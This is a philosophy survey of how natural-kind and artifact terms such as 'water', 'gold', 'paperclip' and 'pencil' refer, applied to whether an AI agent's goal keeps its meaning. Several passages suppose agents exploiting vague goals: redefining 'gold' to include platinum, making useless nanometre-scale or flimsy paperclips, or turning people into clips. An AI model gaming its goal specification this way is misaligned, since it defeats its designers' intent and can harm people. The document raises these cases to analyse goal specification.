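Häggqvist and Wikforss think the problem goes beyond a few awkward kinds. In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms: Myth and Reality* (2018), they argue that Kripke and Putnam's account depends on micro-essentialism, the view that every member of a natural kind has, in every possible world, the same microstructure, which explains its observable properties. They consider this view untenable even if it leaves open what the microstructures are. They would return to a form of descriptivism in which a weighted cluster of descriptions, not limited to obvious features, determines a term's extension.

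Even water is a difficult case for micro-essentialism. A glass of water contains ions as well as H2O molecules, because some of the molecules are always breaking up and forming again. *Externalism without Essentialism* quotes one philosopher's attempt to define water by its microstructure, which has to list several alternatives, including single molecules, a typical mixture of molecules and ions, and ten or more arrangements of molecules that have bonded together.

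Raatikainen accepts much of this but denies that descriptivism follows. In his view, externalism needs a positive answer to only two questions:

- Can two kinds differ in a way that nobody can yet detect?
- Can people refer to a kind before they have a reliable test for it?

Neither answer requires a shared microstructure. The members of a species may instead share a history, and the members of another kind may have overlapping properties, none of which belongs to all of them. The boundaries of a kind may be vague. Kinds may even depend on people's interests, as long as the world determines what belongs to them once the interest is fixed. Raatikainen also points out that Häggqvist and Wikforss mostly defend the use of descriptions to introduce a term, which Kripke had always allowed. Descriptivists have to show that the description then becomes the word's meaning and passes to later speakers.

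His historical examples are persuasive. From the sixteenth century, miners in parts of Germany and Czechoslovakia regularly died of "mountain sickness". People blamed the ores, and arsenic in particular. In 1879 doctors identified the disease as lung cancer, and scientists now attribute it to radon, a radioactive gas that nobody had discovered yet. If "mountain sickness" had meant "the illness that arsenic causes in miners", people would have been referring to the wrong disease for centuries, or to no disease at all.

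An agent with the goal of preventing mountain sickness could first protect miners from arsenic, then learn about radon and ventilate the mines, all without changing its goal. But the example doesn't show that the goal has a sharp boundary. It leaves open, for instance, whether the goal covers lung cancer in a miner who smoked heavily. Raatikainen allows that there are borderline cases and that scientists may settle some of them by convention, which puts him close to LaPorte on this point.

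*Externalism without Essentialism* also rejects Kripke's essences, but it is more pessimistic. Chemists can derive many of water's observable properties from its molecular structure, so finding a different compound with all the same observable properties, as in Putnam's story, would show that something was badly wrong with modern chemistry. But the success of modern chemistry is the main reason to think that microstructure matters for what counts as water, so the discovery would undermine the argument for refusing to call the new liquid water. The paper suggests that there might be no fact about whether people should call it water.

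It also argues that scientists have no single notion of "the same substance". In the theory of fluid flow, liquid water and ice are different, but anything that flows exactly as water does is the same fluid. In elementary chemistry, water and ice are the same substance. In the Standard Model, the theory of fundamental particles, it seems impossible to say clearly which arrangement of particles is water. The paper concludes that, without essences, externalism can't guarantee that scientific words keep their reference when theories change. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, reached a similar view. Kuukkanen's *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2010) explains that Kuhn thought kind terms get their reference from a network of similarities and differences between things, and that a revolution can reorganise the network.

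Words may keep their reference through most discoveries even if nothing guarantees it, as "water" arguably did when chemists learned its composition. The danger that an agent's words will lose their reference seems greatest when the agent moves to a theory at a different scale. An agent that replaced chemistry with the Standard Model might find nothing in its new ontology that clearly counted as water, but it would still have a category for water if it kept its chemistry and added the Standard Model.

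### Letting later theorists decide

Iikawa and Sasaki object that partial reference gives up a claim externalists wanted to make, that someone in the sixteenth century who called Putnam's imaginary compound "water" was wrong. If "water" at the time partially referred to both H2O and the compound, this person said something neither true nor false. Iikawa and Sasaki propose a version of temporal externalism, the view that later events help to determine what earlier words referred to.

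Supporters of the view often use the example of gold and platinum. In the eighteenth century, people identified gold as the metal that only aqua regia dissolved. Platinum, which Europeans came across in South America, has the same property. Chemists gave it a separate name, but they could have chosen to call both metals "gold". Supporters argue that if they had, people who used the word "gold" before the discovery would have been referring to both metals.

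Iikawa and Sasaki combine this idea with Psillos's core descriptions. A term refers to whatever uniquely fits the core causal description that the relevant later theory attaches to it. A later theory is relevant if its users take themselves to be talking about the same thing as the earlier speakers. An earlier word and a later one refer to the same thing if later theorists still accept some of the earlier speakers' descriptions and can explain them with the later core description. On this account, Lavoisier was referring to oxygen despite his mistake about acids, because later chemists still accept his description of a gas that certain experiments produce and can explain it by the structure of oxygen.

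One objection is that later speakers may wrongly think that they share a subject with earlier ones. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that their account allows for this. If Lavoisier's experiment could not have isolated oxygen, modern chemists would be wrong to credit him with having referred to it. Another objection is that we can explain what people said in the past without mentioning anything that happened later. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that only a later theory makes it possible to judge whether earlier speakers succeeded in referring to a natural kind. This reply is less convincing, because a later theory might help historians find out what Lavoisier referred to without having helped to fix his reference.

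Iikawa and Sasaki call reference to natural kinds "provisional", since scientists may always revise their present theories. If so, what an agent's goal about gold covers today depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, and some of those might be the agent's own. Suppose its designers tell it to stockpile gold, and platinum is easier to get. The agent could develop a theory that groups the two metals together as "gold", use it to explain why only aqua regia dissolves them, and believe it was talking about the same thing as its designers. It would then seem to meet the conditions, and platinum would have been part of its goal all along.

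Designers who accepted the proposal would therefore have to specify whose later theories count. If they chose human chemists, the agent would have a reason to wait or ask when its samples did not settle whether the word applied to a metal it had found. But two groups of chemists might make different decisions about the same word, each convinced that it was using the word as its predecessors had. Both groups would pass Iikawa and Sasaki's test of relevance.

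## What makes something a paperclip?

Chemists deciding whether the word "gold" covers platinum can compare the two metals, but examining a paperclip's material helps much less in deciding what makes it a paperclip. A metallurgist could describe it as about ten centimetres of steel wire with a thin coat of zinc, but the same description might fit a hairpin. Philosophers have looked instead at what the thing can do, what people do with it, the history of its design, what its maker meant to make, and the plans people have for using it. These accounts agree about the paperclips on an ordinary desk but disagree when a clip breaks, when somebody finds a new use for it, or when a machine goes on making clips that nobody wants.

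### What it can do and what people do with it

Most people would probably say that a paperclip is a thing for holding sheets of paper together. According to *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, which compares the main accounts, function is the most popular candidate for what unites an artifact kind. Function explains why steel and plastic clips belong together, and why a screwdriver with a magnetic tip is the same sort of tool as one without. But "for holding paper" can mean several things. Soavi (2009), in *Antirealism and Artefact Kinds*, asks whether having a function means being able to do the job, being something people can use for it, having a certain history of selection, or having been designed for it.

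On the capacity account, something is a paperclip if it can now hold a few sheets of paper together. Anybody with some paper can check this. It doesn't matter where the thing came from, and some philosophers think it shouldn't. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, quotes Muhammad Khalidi, who finds it obvious that a broom or a shoe could have materialised on a planet that never had any intelligent life. If so, a piece of wire that a storm bent into two loops could be a paperclip.

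But staples, clothes pegs and carpenters' C-clamps can also hold paper, so the capacity to hold paper is not enough to make something a paperclip. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, because a clip that has lost its spring is a bad paperclip, but on this account it isn't a paperclip at all. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that no account of function that ignores history can deal properly with things that are unable to perform their functions. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009) makes a related point about telephones, which are always liable to malfunction because of the kind of thing they are. A defender of the capacity account could include anything that would hold paper after a small repair, but then a reel of wire might be a paperclip too.

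On the account based on actual use, something is a paperclip if people use it to clip paper. The best argument for this account is that how people use an object sometimes determines what it is, whatever its maker intended. Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, imagines that Alexander Graham Bell intended the telephone only as an aid for people with poor hearing, and that later users used it to talk over long distances. Even if that were true, it would be odd to call telephones hearing aids.

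Juvshik's later paper, *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, describes a real case from climbing. Manufacturers first made the figure-eight, a metal device, for abseiling (sliding down a rope). Climbers then began to use it for belaying (controlling a partner's rope), although it is slightly less safe for that. Some manufacturers now market it for both. The philosopher Marcel Scheele concludes that it has become a belaying device.

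Still, use alone can't settle what counts as a paperclip. If only used clips counted, an unopened box would contain no paperclips. Koslicki points out that an invention might never find any users, and an account based only on users could not explain what kind of thing it was. Counting every casual use would have the opposite problem of including too much. The philosopher Larry Wright distinguished what a thing functions as from its function. In an example from *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, a towel can function as a cover for snacks, but its function is to dry hands.

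### Copies of earlier clips

Wright's distinction depends on history. Shops sell towels because earlier towels dried hands, not because a towel once covered some snacks. Similarly, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the sound they make is only a side effect.

Millikan developed this idea into a theory of proper functions. The proper function of an item is the effect that led people, or some natural process, to reproduce earlier items of its type. Some early paperclips held paper well, so customers bought more of them and factories copied the design. Today's clip exists partly because its predecessors held paper, so holding paper is its proper function. A clip made too brittle to use still has this function but fails to perform it. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, recommends the same theory for artifacts in general over accounts based on makers' intentions,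 current uses or capacities.

The philosopher Crawford Elder argues that many artifacts belong to copied kinds, whose members share a shape, a proper function and a place in history. Animal species can be copied kinds too. People make screwdrivers, but on Elder's account their intentions are not part of what a screwdriver is, so he can hold that screwdrivers are as independent of minds as natural things are.

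On this account, an accidental duplicate of an artifact does not count as an artifact of the same kind. Juvshik describes a case in which lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and its atoms happen to form an exact duplicate of a 2006 Honda Civic. Nobody copied it from earlier cars, so it isn't a car. Some philosophers feel sure that it is one, but Juvshik suggests that they are imagining themselves driving it away, and so confuse something that could become a car with something that already is one. He would let whichever theory does best on ordinary cases decide such far-fetched ones. That seems reasonable, but it means that the far-fetched cases can't help anyone choose a theory.

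The first paperclip is a more serious difficulty, because it had no predecessors. Millikan answers that an item can also have a derived proper function, which comes from whatever produced it. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends derived functions as essential to any theory of this kind, against critics who think that such theories can't assign functions to new traits. The first paperclip could then derive its function from its inventor's intention to make something that held paper. This is a good answer, but it gives the maker's intention a role that Elder wanted to avoid.

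Elder's kinds are also much narrower than the categories ordinary words name. Corkscrews vary so much in shape that "corkscrew" does not name a copied kind, though "winged corkscrew", whose design goes back to an 1888 patent, does. "Paperclip" probably does not name a copied kind either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inventors obtained separate patents for different types of paperclip. A goal about copied kinds might therefore have to specify a particular design.

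Finally, some artifacts have never done what people made them for. In the seventeenth century, makers produced large numbers of beaked masks to protect wearers from the plague, but the masks could not do this. The philosopher Beth Preston calls such functions phantom functions. If a proper function has to be an effect that earlier items really had, protection from the plague was not the function of a plague mask, though a historian would probably say it was.

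### What the maker meant to make

Staples show that sharing a function is not enough to make two things the same kind of artifact, and it may not be necessary either. According to *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out in 1996 that people build some chairs and ships only for exhibition. He argued that someone can make a chair without intending anybody to sit on it, but that it is hard to see how they could make one without intending it to be a chair.

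The philosopher Simon Evnine defends the view that function determines what kind of artifact something is. He replies that an exhibition chair is made to be looked at, but still has the function of seating a person because that function belongs to chairs as a kind. This reply works fairly well for chairs and would work for a gold paperclip in a museum, but it works less well for paintings, which have no obvious function in common.

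If intention is what matters, it needs some limits, since people can fail to make what they intend. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Risto Hilpinen sets out three conditions:

- The existence of the object, and some of its properties, depend on its maker's intention to make a certain kind of thing.
- The object fits at least one description of a kind of thing that was part of this intention.
- The maker accepts that it does.

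If nothing about the object fits, the maker has produced only scrap. Thomasson's condition also rules out makers who have the wrong idea of the kind. In Bloom's example, a person pushes dirt into a pile and calls it a chair. The pile isn't a chair, partly because its maker doesn't know what chairs are like.

This account can handle many awkward cases. A broken paperclip is still the product of a largely successful attempt to make one. The inventor of a new kind of artifact has no earlier makers to agree with, so their own idea determines which features matter. Factory workers need not know what they are making. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, Harry makes carabiners (metal clips used by climbers) without any idea what they are for. Juvshik replies that the relevant intention is the designer's, and that Harry only assembles the product.

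Juvshik extends the account to reused and accidental things through what he calls appropriation. Someone can turn driftwood into a wine rack by taking it home and using it as one, without carving it. In another example, Sophie knocks over some wood and glue in her garage, and the pieces happen to stick together in the shape of a chair. On Juvshik's view, they become a chair when she brings them inside to sit on. The person has to do something with the object and intend its new role to last, so using a coffee mug once to hold down papers doesn't make it a paperweight. The object must also be able to do the job reasonably well.

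Koslicki argues that accounts like these give the maker too much power. Their supporters accept that a broken thermometer is still a thermometer, and many also accept that someone can make an artifact out of a found object without changing it. Koslicki asks why a person couldn't then make a thermometer that doesn't work just by picking up a pen and deciding that it is a thermometer. Juvshik answers that a pen can't measure temperature well enough for anyone to appropriate it as a thermometer. But this answer relies on what the object can do, which the appeal to intention seemed to make less important.

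In his later paper, Juvshik also gives up the claim that an artifact always needs a successful maker. Georgia O'Keeffe regarded some of her early paintings, including *Red and Green II* (1916), as failures and tried to destroy them, but galleries have since exhibited them as paintings. Juvshik concludes that a group's acceptance can replace the maker's success. Some artifacts depend on the maker's intention, some on acceptance by a group, and most on both.

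### Plans for using it

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, start from what users do. They define a use plan, in a passage Juvshik quotes, as "a goal-directed series of considered actions" in which handling the object helps to reach the goal. The plan for a paperclip is to line up the sheets, open the loops a little and slide the clip over the edge. Their paper *Developing plans of use* describes engineering design as working out such plans for users. In *Produced to Use*, they argue that function can't be the basis of a definition of artifacts, and they propose that artifacts are objects that figure in use plans.

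Defining an artifact by a plan for its use has clear advantages over defining it by its actual use. The clips in an unopened box are already part of a plan that millions of people know. When climbers began to belay with the figure-eight, they gave an existing object a new plan. And if someone follows the plan competently and the papers still come loose, we can easily say that the clip has failed.

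The main objection is that people can have plans for using natural objects too. Someone who keeps a smooth stone to hold down papers has a plan for using it, even though nobody made the stone. Houkes and Vermaas acknowledge that their view conflicts with the common idea that artifacts are not natural objects. They consider defining artifacts as things people have produced, but they find that this definition may reduce to the plan-based one and does not easily distinguish one kind of artifact from another. The plan-based view has a similar problem with paperclips, because people also use them to reset electronic devices. A supporter of the view has to say which plan makes something a paperclip.

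Each of these accounts has its own weakness, and simply combining them doesn't solve the problem. *Theories of Technical Functions* sorts theories of function into three basic types, based on intentions, on what an item does, or on its history. Their strengths and weaknesses complement each other, but simple combinations keep the old faults or create new ones. *Artifact Concept Pluralism* recommends using different concepts for different purposes. Archaeologists, for example, often classify objects by shape alone, because the shape is what they can see. This is sensible advice for archaeologists, who can change concepts when their questions change, but someone writing a goal for a machine has to decide which concept the goal uses.

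### Petersen's questions

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the goal of maximising paperclips is badly underspecified. This is a step towards his larger argument that a superintelligence would have to reason about its final goals and might become ethical by doing so. He asks whether staples and C-clamps count as paperclips, and then asks about some stranger things:

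- objects in the shape of a paperclip that are only 20 nanometres long
- clips so flimsy that they would snap if anyone tried to use them
- clips in a computer simulation with the same structure as the real world
- clips just like those on our desks, in a world where the machine is turning all the paper and all the people into more clips

Designers can't avoid these questions by scanning a paperclip and telling the machine to make more things like it. Petersen points out that they would still have to say what "like it" means, since things can resemble a paperclip in their history or in the dust on their surface. Samples worked better for water because they shared one chemical nature that the agent could discover.

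The questions about size and strength matter because a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to make them tiny and thin. An ordinary clip is about three centimetres long, 1.5 million times the length of a 20-nanometre clip. The amount of steel shrinks with the cube of the length, so one ordinary clip contains enough steel for more than three billion billion of the tiny ones.

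Petersen leaves his questions open, but the accounts imply answers, some of which depend on how strictly a supporter reads the account.

| What makes it a paperclip | 20 nanometres long | Snaps at a touch | Exists in a simulation | No paper or people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can hold paper | No | No | No, unless simulated paper counts | Yes |
| People use it to hold paper | No | No | Only if simulated people count | No |
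| It is a copy of clips that held paper | Probably not | Yes if by mistake, no if by design | Probably not | Yes at first, doubtful later |
| Its maker meant to make a paperclip | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the maker thinks simulated clips are paperclips | Yes |
| Its maker meant to make one and shared earlier makers' idea of a paperclip | Probably not | Yes if by mistake, no if by design | Probably not | Yes |
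| It figures in a plan for holding paper | No | Yes if by mistake, no if by design | Only if simulated users count | Only if a past plan is enough |

A sheet of office paper is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, 5,000 times the length of the tiny clip. The machine would have copied the shape of earlier clips, but not the size that made the shape useful, so the history of paperclips gives little reason to count the result as one. Nor is it merely a defective clip on Lynne Rudder Baker's account of malfunction, which Koslicki describes. On that account, a thing malfunctions only if its job is physically possible and a competent user operates it in the intended conditions. An amulet that fails to ward off evil spirits does not malfunction, because its job is impossible. The tiny clip does not malfunction either, because it could not possibly hold paper.

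It is harder to say whether a clip too flimsy to hold paper is a paperclip. Every factory makes some bad clips, and on most accounts these are still paperclips. But a machine that saves steel by making all its clips too weak to use has adopted a design that never held paper, so their weakness is not a mistake. The machine would soon be copying that design from its own useless clips. One clip could therefore be a faulty paperclip while a physically identical one was not a paperclip.

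A simulated paperclip can't hold real paper, but it might hold simulated paper for a simulated office worker. Anyone who counts that paper and that worker as real enough should probably count the clip too. If the simulation contains only clips, most of the accounts give no reason to count them as paperclips.

In the case without paper or people, the clips themselves are not defective. A paperclip on the moon could hold paper if there were any there, so on the capacity account it is still a paperclip. Baker's conditions give a similar result. She holds that a car that has run out of petrol is not malfunctioning, and likewise nothing is wrong with a clip that has no paper to hold.

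### The machine as maker

If being a paperclip depends on the maker's intention, the machine's own intention might make its products paperclips, provided that it has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia does not restrict intentional making to humans. It describes a New Caledonian crow, Betty, who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a pipe.

Juvshik applies his view to machines using the example of a factory that makes frozen yogurt. If a sophisticated AI that is a genuine agent runs the factory, its intention to make frozen yogurt is enough to make the product frozen yogurt. If a simple program runs the factory, whether the product is frozen yogurt depends on the intentions of the people who designed the process. He is less sure about a learning algorithm that teaches itself to make yogurt but falls short of being an agent. Its product might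 not be frozen yogurt until somebody accepted it as such. In 2021, he thought that no existing AI had intentions, but that machines with them were likely in the near future.

The difference matters for Petersen's machine. If it is only a program, the relevant intention belongs to the company that built it. The company wanted clips that would hold paper, so the tiny clips would be failures, however many there were. If the machine is an agent, and any maker's idea of a paperclip will do, it can satisfy its goal with whatever it sincerely takes to be a paperclip. Koslicki complains that intentions have too much power, and here that power becomes a practical danger, because the machine decides what counts as a paperclip while trying to increase the number of paperclips.

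Thomasson's stricter condition would prevent some of this. The machine's idea of a paperclip would have to largely match that of earlier makers, who presumably thought of paperclips as things that could hold paper. But the condition applies only to how a clip is made, and Juvshik notes that artifacts can outlive their makers. A machine with the right idea could therefore go on making ordinary steel clips after the last person had died, and they would all be paperclips.

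Only the account based on actual use clearly requires people to keep clipping paper. A supporter of use plans might require it too, if a plan has to belong to somebody who could still carry it out. The machine would have its own plan for the clips, but only to make and count them. On the historical account, people must have clipped paper in the past, and later clips must exist because of this. The machine's first clips would easily meet this condition, since the company asked for paperclips because they were useful. After a million years, the machine might be copying clips only because they counted toward its goal. The clips' history would still lead back to offices, but holding paper would no longer explain why new ones were made.

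Petersen remarks that the machine would be "considerably less threatening" if something needed a realistic chance of being useful to count as a paperclip. This is a stronger condition than capacity, since a clip on the moon can hold paper but may have no chance of ever doing so. Under Petersen's condition, if a machine turned the last office worker into paperclips, most of its clips would stop counting as paperclips. The machine would also have little reason to make far more clips than people could use.

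But the machine would still be dangerous. It might keep people alive and make them clip paper all day. Petersen's remark also assumes that the users are people. If the machine could be the user, it could cut down the forests for paper and clip the sheets together itself, and it would not need people at all.

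## Do artifact terms refer in the same way as natural-kind terms?

Philosophers could agree that something is a paperclip because it is for holding paper and still disagree about how the word "paperclip" refers. Speakers may know what paperclips are for and apply the word to whatever fits that description. Or they may have attached the word to samples, as they did with "water", in which case everyone could be wrong about what the samples are for. An agent with a goal about paperclips could then discover that paperclips are nothing like what its designers believed. Philosophers have argued about this since 1975, mostly using pencils as the example.

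### Pencils that turn out to be alive

Putnam thought that "pencil" refers in the same way as "water". In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, he borrowed a story from the philosopher Rogers Albritton in which people discover that pencils are organisms, with nerves and offspring that grow into full-sized pencils.

Putnam gives two versions of the story. In one, the pencils on Earth are ordinary artifacts and only those on Twin Earth are organisms, although the people there believe exactly what we believe about pencils. Putnam thinks that visitors from Earth who found this out would say that the things on Twin Earth aren't pencils. In the other, all the pencils on Earth have always been organisms, and Putnam thinks we would then say that pencils are organisms. He concludes that "pencil" refers to whatever has the same nature as the normal local examples, and that people could discover that pencils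 are not artifacts.

If Putnam is right, a goal about pencils is much like a goal about water. Suppose an agent aims to keep a school supplied with pencils, and it discovers that pencils are organisms. Its goal still covers the same objects, so the agent might start to breed them. If it made sticks of wood and graphite, these would not be pencils, even if the children could write well with them.

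Putnam did not explain what it takes for two pencils to have the same nature. Marconi (2013) remarks in *Pencils Have a Point* that Putnam can't have meant that they consist of the same material, because he knew that people make spoons from iron, aluminium and silver. Stephen Schwartz found another gap in 1978. If someone uses "pencil" to mean "thin stick for writing with", she would call the organisms pencils too, because they fit her description. She would refuse only if her description included "artifact", and Schwartz saw no need for that. So people who go by descriptions might also say that pencils had turned out to be organisms.

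Putnam could reply that no single description gives both of his verdicts. A speaker whose description of pencils includes "artifact" will not count the Twin Earth objects as pencils, but she will also have to deny that our pencils could be organisms. If her description leaves the word out, she will have to count the objects on both planets as pencils. But this reply works only if people would refuse to call the Twin Earth objects pencils, which is doubtful if those objects write as well as ours.

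Olivero (2018), in *Putnam on Artifactual Kind Terms*, makes a more basic objection, which Marconi had mentioned only in passing. If pencils were organisms, "pencil" would be a natural-kind word like "tiger", and most philosophers in this debate already accept that samples fix the reference of "tiger". So Putnam's story shows only that "pencil" might turn out to be a natural-kind word, not how it refers if pencils are the artifacts we take them to be. To show that, Putnam needed a case in which pencils are artifacts and everyone is wrong about what sort of artifact they are.

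This objection seems correct. Olivero (2021), in *‘Pencil’, ‘Water’, ‘Christianity’*, also considers a way around it. A defender of Putnam could say that a word has externalist reference as long as people might be wrong about whether it names a natural kind or an artifact kind. She objects that nobody could then tell how a word refers without first investigating the things it refers to. A committed externalist might accept this, but it would be awkward for the agent's designers, who have to write the goal before that investigation is finished.

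### The persistence of descriptions

Schwartz also argued that pencils have no underlying nature to discover. Something is a pencil because of its form and function, which are on the surface. He thought it made no sense to research what a sloop (a type of sailing boat) is, the way chemists researched what water is. His critics pointed out that people do make discoveries about artifacts. For example, engineers laid copper wire to distribute power and later found that it could also carry data. But this was a discovery about what copper wire can do, and Marconi doubts that such research usually shows what an artifact is.

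In 1982 James Nelson improved on Putnam's story. He imagined that pencils are devices that aliens use to manipulate people, and that nobody has ever written with one because the aliens have created the illusion that pencils make marks on paper. Any description of pencils would surely mention writing, so the devices wouldn't fit it, but Nelson held that "pencil" would still refer to them. His devices are artifacts, so Olivero's objection to Putnam's organisms does not apply to them.

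Schwartz replied that people would still need something to write with, so they would make wooden cylinders with graphite inside. He thought everyone would regard these as real pencils, unlike the "impostor ones from Mars". People would still use the old description to decide what counts as a pencil, even though it had been false of everything they used to call a pencil. By contrast, XYZ fits the usual description of water but does not count as water.

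In Marconi's example, chairs turn out to be holograms from outer space, and nobody has ever really sat on one. Carpenters could easily make something that people could sit on, and people would probably call it a chair. Marconi calls this the persistence of descriptions and considers it crucial to the debate.

An externalist can answer that people would then be using an old word for a new kind of thing. Marconi replies that they would have no reason to think of the furniture as new, because it would do what they had always believed chairs did. They would say that the holograms had never been chairs. This is a prediction about an imaginary case, and an externalist may not share it. (Psychologists and philosophers have since tested some predictions of this sort on ordinary speakers.)

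Marconi also relies on a comparison with Putnam's imagined cats, which turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought we would go on calling them cats. Marconi suggests that we might do so because we can't make a real cat to replace the robot, whereas we can make a real chair. This explanation is weak, because biologists may one day be able to make a cat, and it would be strange if the reference of "cat" depended on their progress. His better explanation is that the robots really did behave like cats and live with people, so most of our beliefs about them were true, whereas the pencils in Nelson's story had never done what people believed they did. This also explains why people might well go on calling Albritton's organisms pencils, since they could write with them.

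In Nelson's story, if samples fix the reference of "pencil", the agent supplying the school should find more alien devices. If the description still fixes it, the agent learns that the school has never had a pencil and should start making some. Its goal would then apply to none of the objects it seemed to cover, but unlike a goal about phlogiston, it would still be quite easy to achieve.

### Can everyone be wrong about what they make?

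Hilary Kornblith defended Putnam in 1980 with a story about a Martian anthropologist who finds a doorstop, doesn't know what it is for, and names its kind "glug". Kornblith holds that "glug" refers to doorstops, so a word can refer to an artifact kind even if the person who introduced it knew nothing about the kind.

Marconi objects that nothing the Martian said or did shows which kind he named. Suppose the doorstop is a block of iron. It is also a weight, an iron object and perhaps a primitive weapon. If the Martian then came across a wooden wedge used as a doorstop, he would have no reason to call it a glug, and he might well use the word for other iron blocks that have never held a door open. This is the qua problem again. Kornblith could reply that the Martian meant whatever kind the makers had in mind, and Marconi agrees that an archaeologist might use a word this way for an object from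 a lost civilisation. But the makers' idea of the object would then determine what the word referred to.

In 2007 Kornblith added that many people can talk about rheostats without being able to describe one, because they rely on experts. This is true, but Olivero objects that it is weaker than Putnam's claim about water. In 1750 even the experts did not know what water was. To show that "rheostat" works like "water", Kornblith would need a community in which nobody knows what rheostats are, not even the people who make them.

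Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, explains why the makers of pencils can't all be wholly wrong about what pencils are, as everyone could be about gold. To make something on purpose, a maker needs some idea of what would count as success. Thomasson imagines an inventor who says she is making a "whitzool" and, when asked what that is, can answer only "one of these". We would doubt that she was trying to make any kind of thing. Pencils also have to result from largely successful attempts to make them, so any pencils that exist must largely match their makers' idea of a pencil.

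Thomasson limits this protection from error to makers, including designers and others responsible for production, so customers may be completely wrong. Outsiders can refer to toasters as "whatever is of the same artifactual kind as these" without knowing what toasters do, but only because someone else knows. People can also be wrong about whether they are makers. On her reading of Nelson's story, the people who believe they make pencils have made nothing, the aliens have made monitoring devices, and there are no pencils.

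Marconi criticises the 2007 version of her view. He argues that if the aliens are the makers, their idea determines what a pencil is, and people could not call their new writing instruments pencils. But this doesn't follow from her 2003 account, because the aliens never meant to make pencils. On that account, the first people to make a working stick of wood and graphite would also be the first to make a pencil, which is the verdict Schwartz gave. Marconi has a stronger point when he says that users' ideas may matter more than makers', as the climbers showed when they began to belay with a device made for abseiling.

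On Thomasson's account, the agent could find out that the school has no pencils, but not that pencils are something quite unlike what their makers intended. Its goal could still become unclear, because makers' ideas change over time. Thomasson allows for this with words such as "bottle", which has come to cover plastic baby bottles as well as glass milk bottles. Her most awkward example is "knickers", which comes from knickerbockers, the loose breeches that men wore in the 1850s. Makers gradually developed these into sportswear in one direction and women's underwear in another. An agent that had supplied a town with knickers throughout this period would at some point have had to choose between the two, even though nobody had discovered anything new about knickers.

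### The point of a pencil

By 2013 there were several defences of Putnam, and Marconi set out what any of them would have to show. He argues that a word has externalist reference only if it meets two requirements:

- The things it applies to share a nature, meaning a set of features that they must have and that nothing else has.
- This nature determines what the word applies to even if the whole community is ignorant of it or wrong about it.

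Marconi argues that the things many everyday artifact words name don't share a nature. Function can't be that nature, because people sometimes keep the word when the function changes. Before 1950 manufacturers made aspirin because it relieved pain, and now they make it because it also prevents blood clots. On Millikan's theory, a new tablet therefore has a proper function that an old one lacked, yet people call them both aspirin. Nelson suggested a combination of structure and function, but ovens differ in structure, since they can burn wood, coal or gas, or use microwaves. Different languages also group artifacts differently. An armchair is a chair in English, but in French a *fauteuil* is not a *chaise*. If chairs had a hidden nature, speakers of one of these languages would have been wrong about it for centuries.

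He also thinks a community could hardly be ignorant of what its own artifacts are for, although individual makers do make mistakes. Nikola Tesla believed that one of his receivers was picking up signals from extraterrestrial beings, when the signals came from around Jupiter. But the receiver worked, and other scientists did not share his belief.

Marconi himself proposes that people apply artifact words mainly according to what he calls an artifact's point, its role in the lives of the people who use it. The point includes more than the function. Pencils can leave graphite on paper, people use them to do so, and factories keep making them for this reason. Someone could know all this and still not know that people choose pencils over pens because pencil marks are easy to erase and people change their minds. Nobody could learn this by examining a pencil, because it is a fact about the users.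 Marconi imagines an alien scientist who does not eat through a mouth and concludes that forks belong to a ritual. The alien could not correct this mistake just by measuring forks.

His example of the telephone shows how people can keep using a word for an artifact that changes greatly but keeps its role. Mobile phones look very different from the telephones of the early twentieth century and work on different physical principles, but people call them phones because they have the same place in daily life. The role explains less well why people stop extending a word, since two-way radios also let people talk at a distance but nobody calls them telephones. So even an agent that understood the point of pencils perfectly might not know exactly which things people would call pencils.

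Marconi does not think that all artifact words work in the same way. He distinguishes at least three varieties, and scientific discoveries would affect a goal differently in each case:

| Variety | Examples | What determines what the word covers | What a discovery could do to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of quasi-natural kinds | Aspirin, bronze, gunpowder | The physical or biological nature of the samples | Redescribe or split the kind, as with water or jade |
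| Criterial names | Screwdriver, Pearsall mousetrap | A description that speakers know or can look up | Show that some object does not fit the description |
| Family names | Chair, boat, oven | Loose resemblances, with no fixed test | Little, but a new invention could create a case that nobody has decided |

People made bronze and gunpowder long before they knew any chemistry, so whole communities were ignorant of the nature of these substances. By contrast, a 1968 patent describes the Pearsall mousetrap, and anything that doesn't fit the patent is not a Pearsall mousetrap. No patent describes screwdrivers in general, but we would not think that someone understood the word "screwdriver" if she didn't know what screwdrivers were for.

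Marconi doesn't place "pencil" in any of these groups. It seems closest to "screwdriver", since pencils don't vary much in shape and almost everyone who knows the word knows what they are for. In that case, scientific discoveries are unlikely to change what counts as a pencil for the agent supplying the school. A new product could still cause trouble. If a company sells an electronic stylus under the name "pencil", the agent can't find out whether its goal covers the stylus by examining how the stylus is made.

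### One account for every common noun

In *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*, Bianchi defends semantic uniformity, the principle that all common nouns work in the same way. He thinks philosophers have been too quick to separate "pencil" from "tiger", since both are common nouns and behave alike in sentences. He says it would be bizarre if people's names referred in one way and the names of lakes in another, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies uniformity.

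Bianchi grants Schwartz, for the sake of argument, that pencils share only superficial features and that samples do not determine what counts as a pencil. He argues that "pencil" could still work like "tiger". He takes a kind to be just a grouping that someone found interesting enough to name. A kind term names such a grouping, and speakers pass it along a chain as they do a person's name. The person who introduces the term can use samples or a description. For example, chemists could name an element in the periodic table before anyone had found it in nature. People design artifacts and may be able to describe them before they exist, so it would be no surprise if they introduced artifact terms by description more often than natural-kind terms. Bianchi sees this as a difference between the kinds of thing, not in how the words refer.

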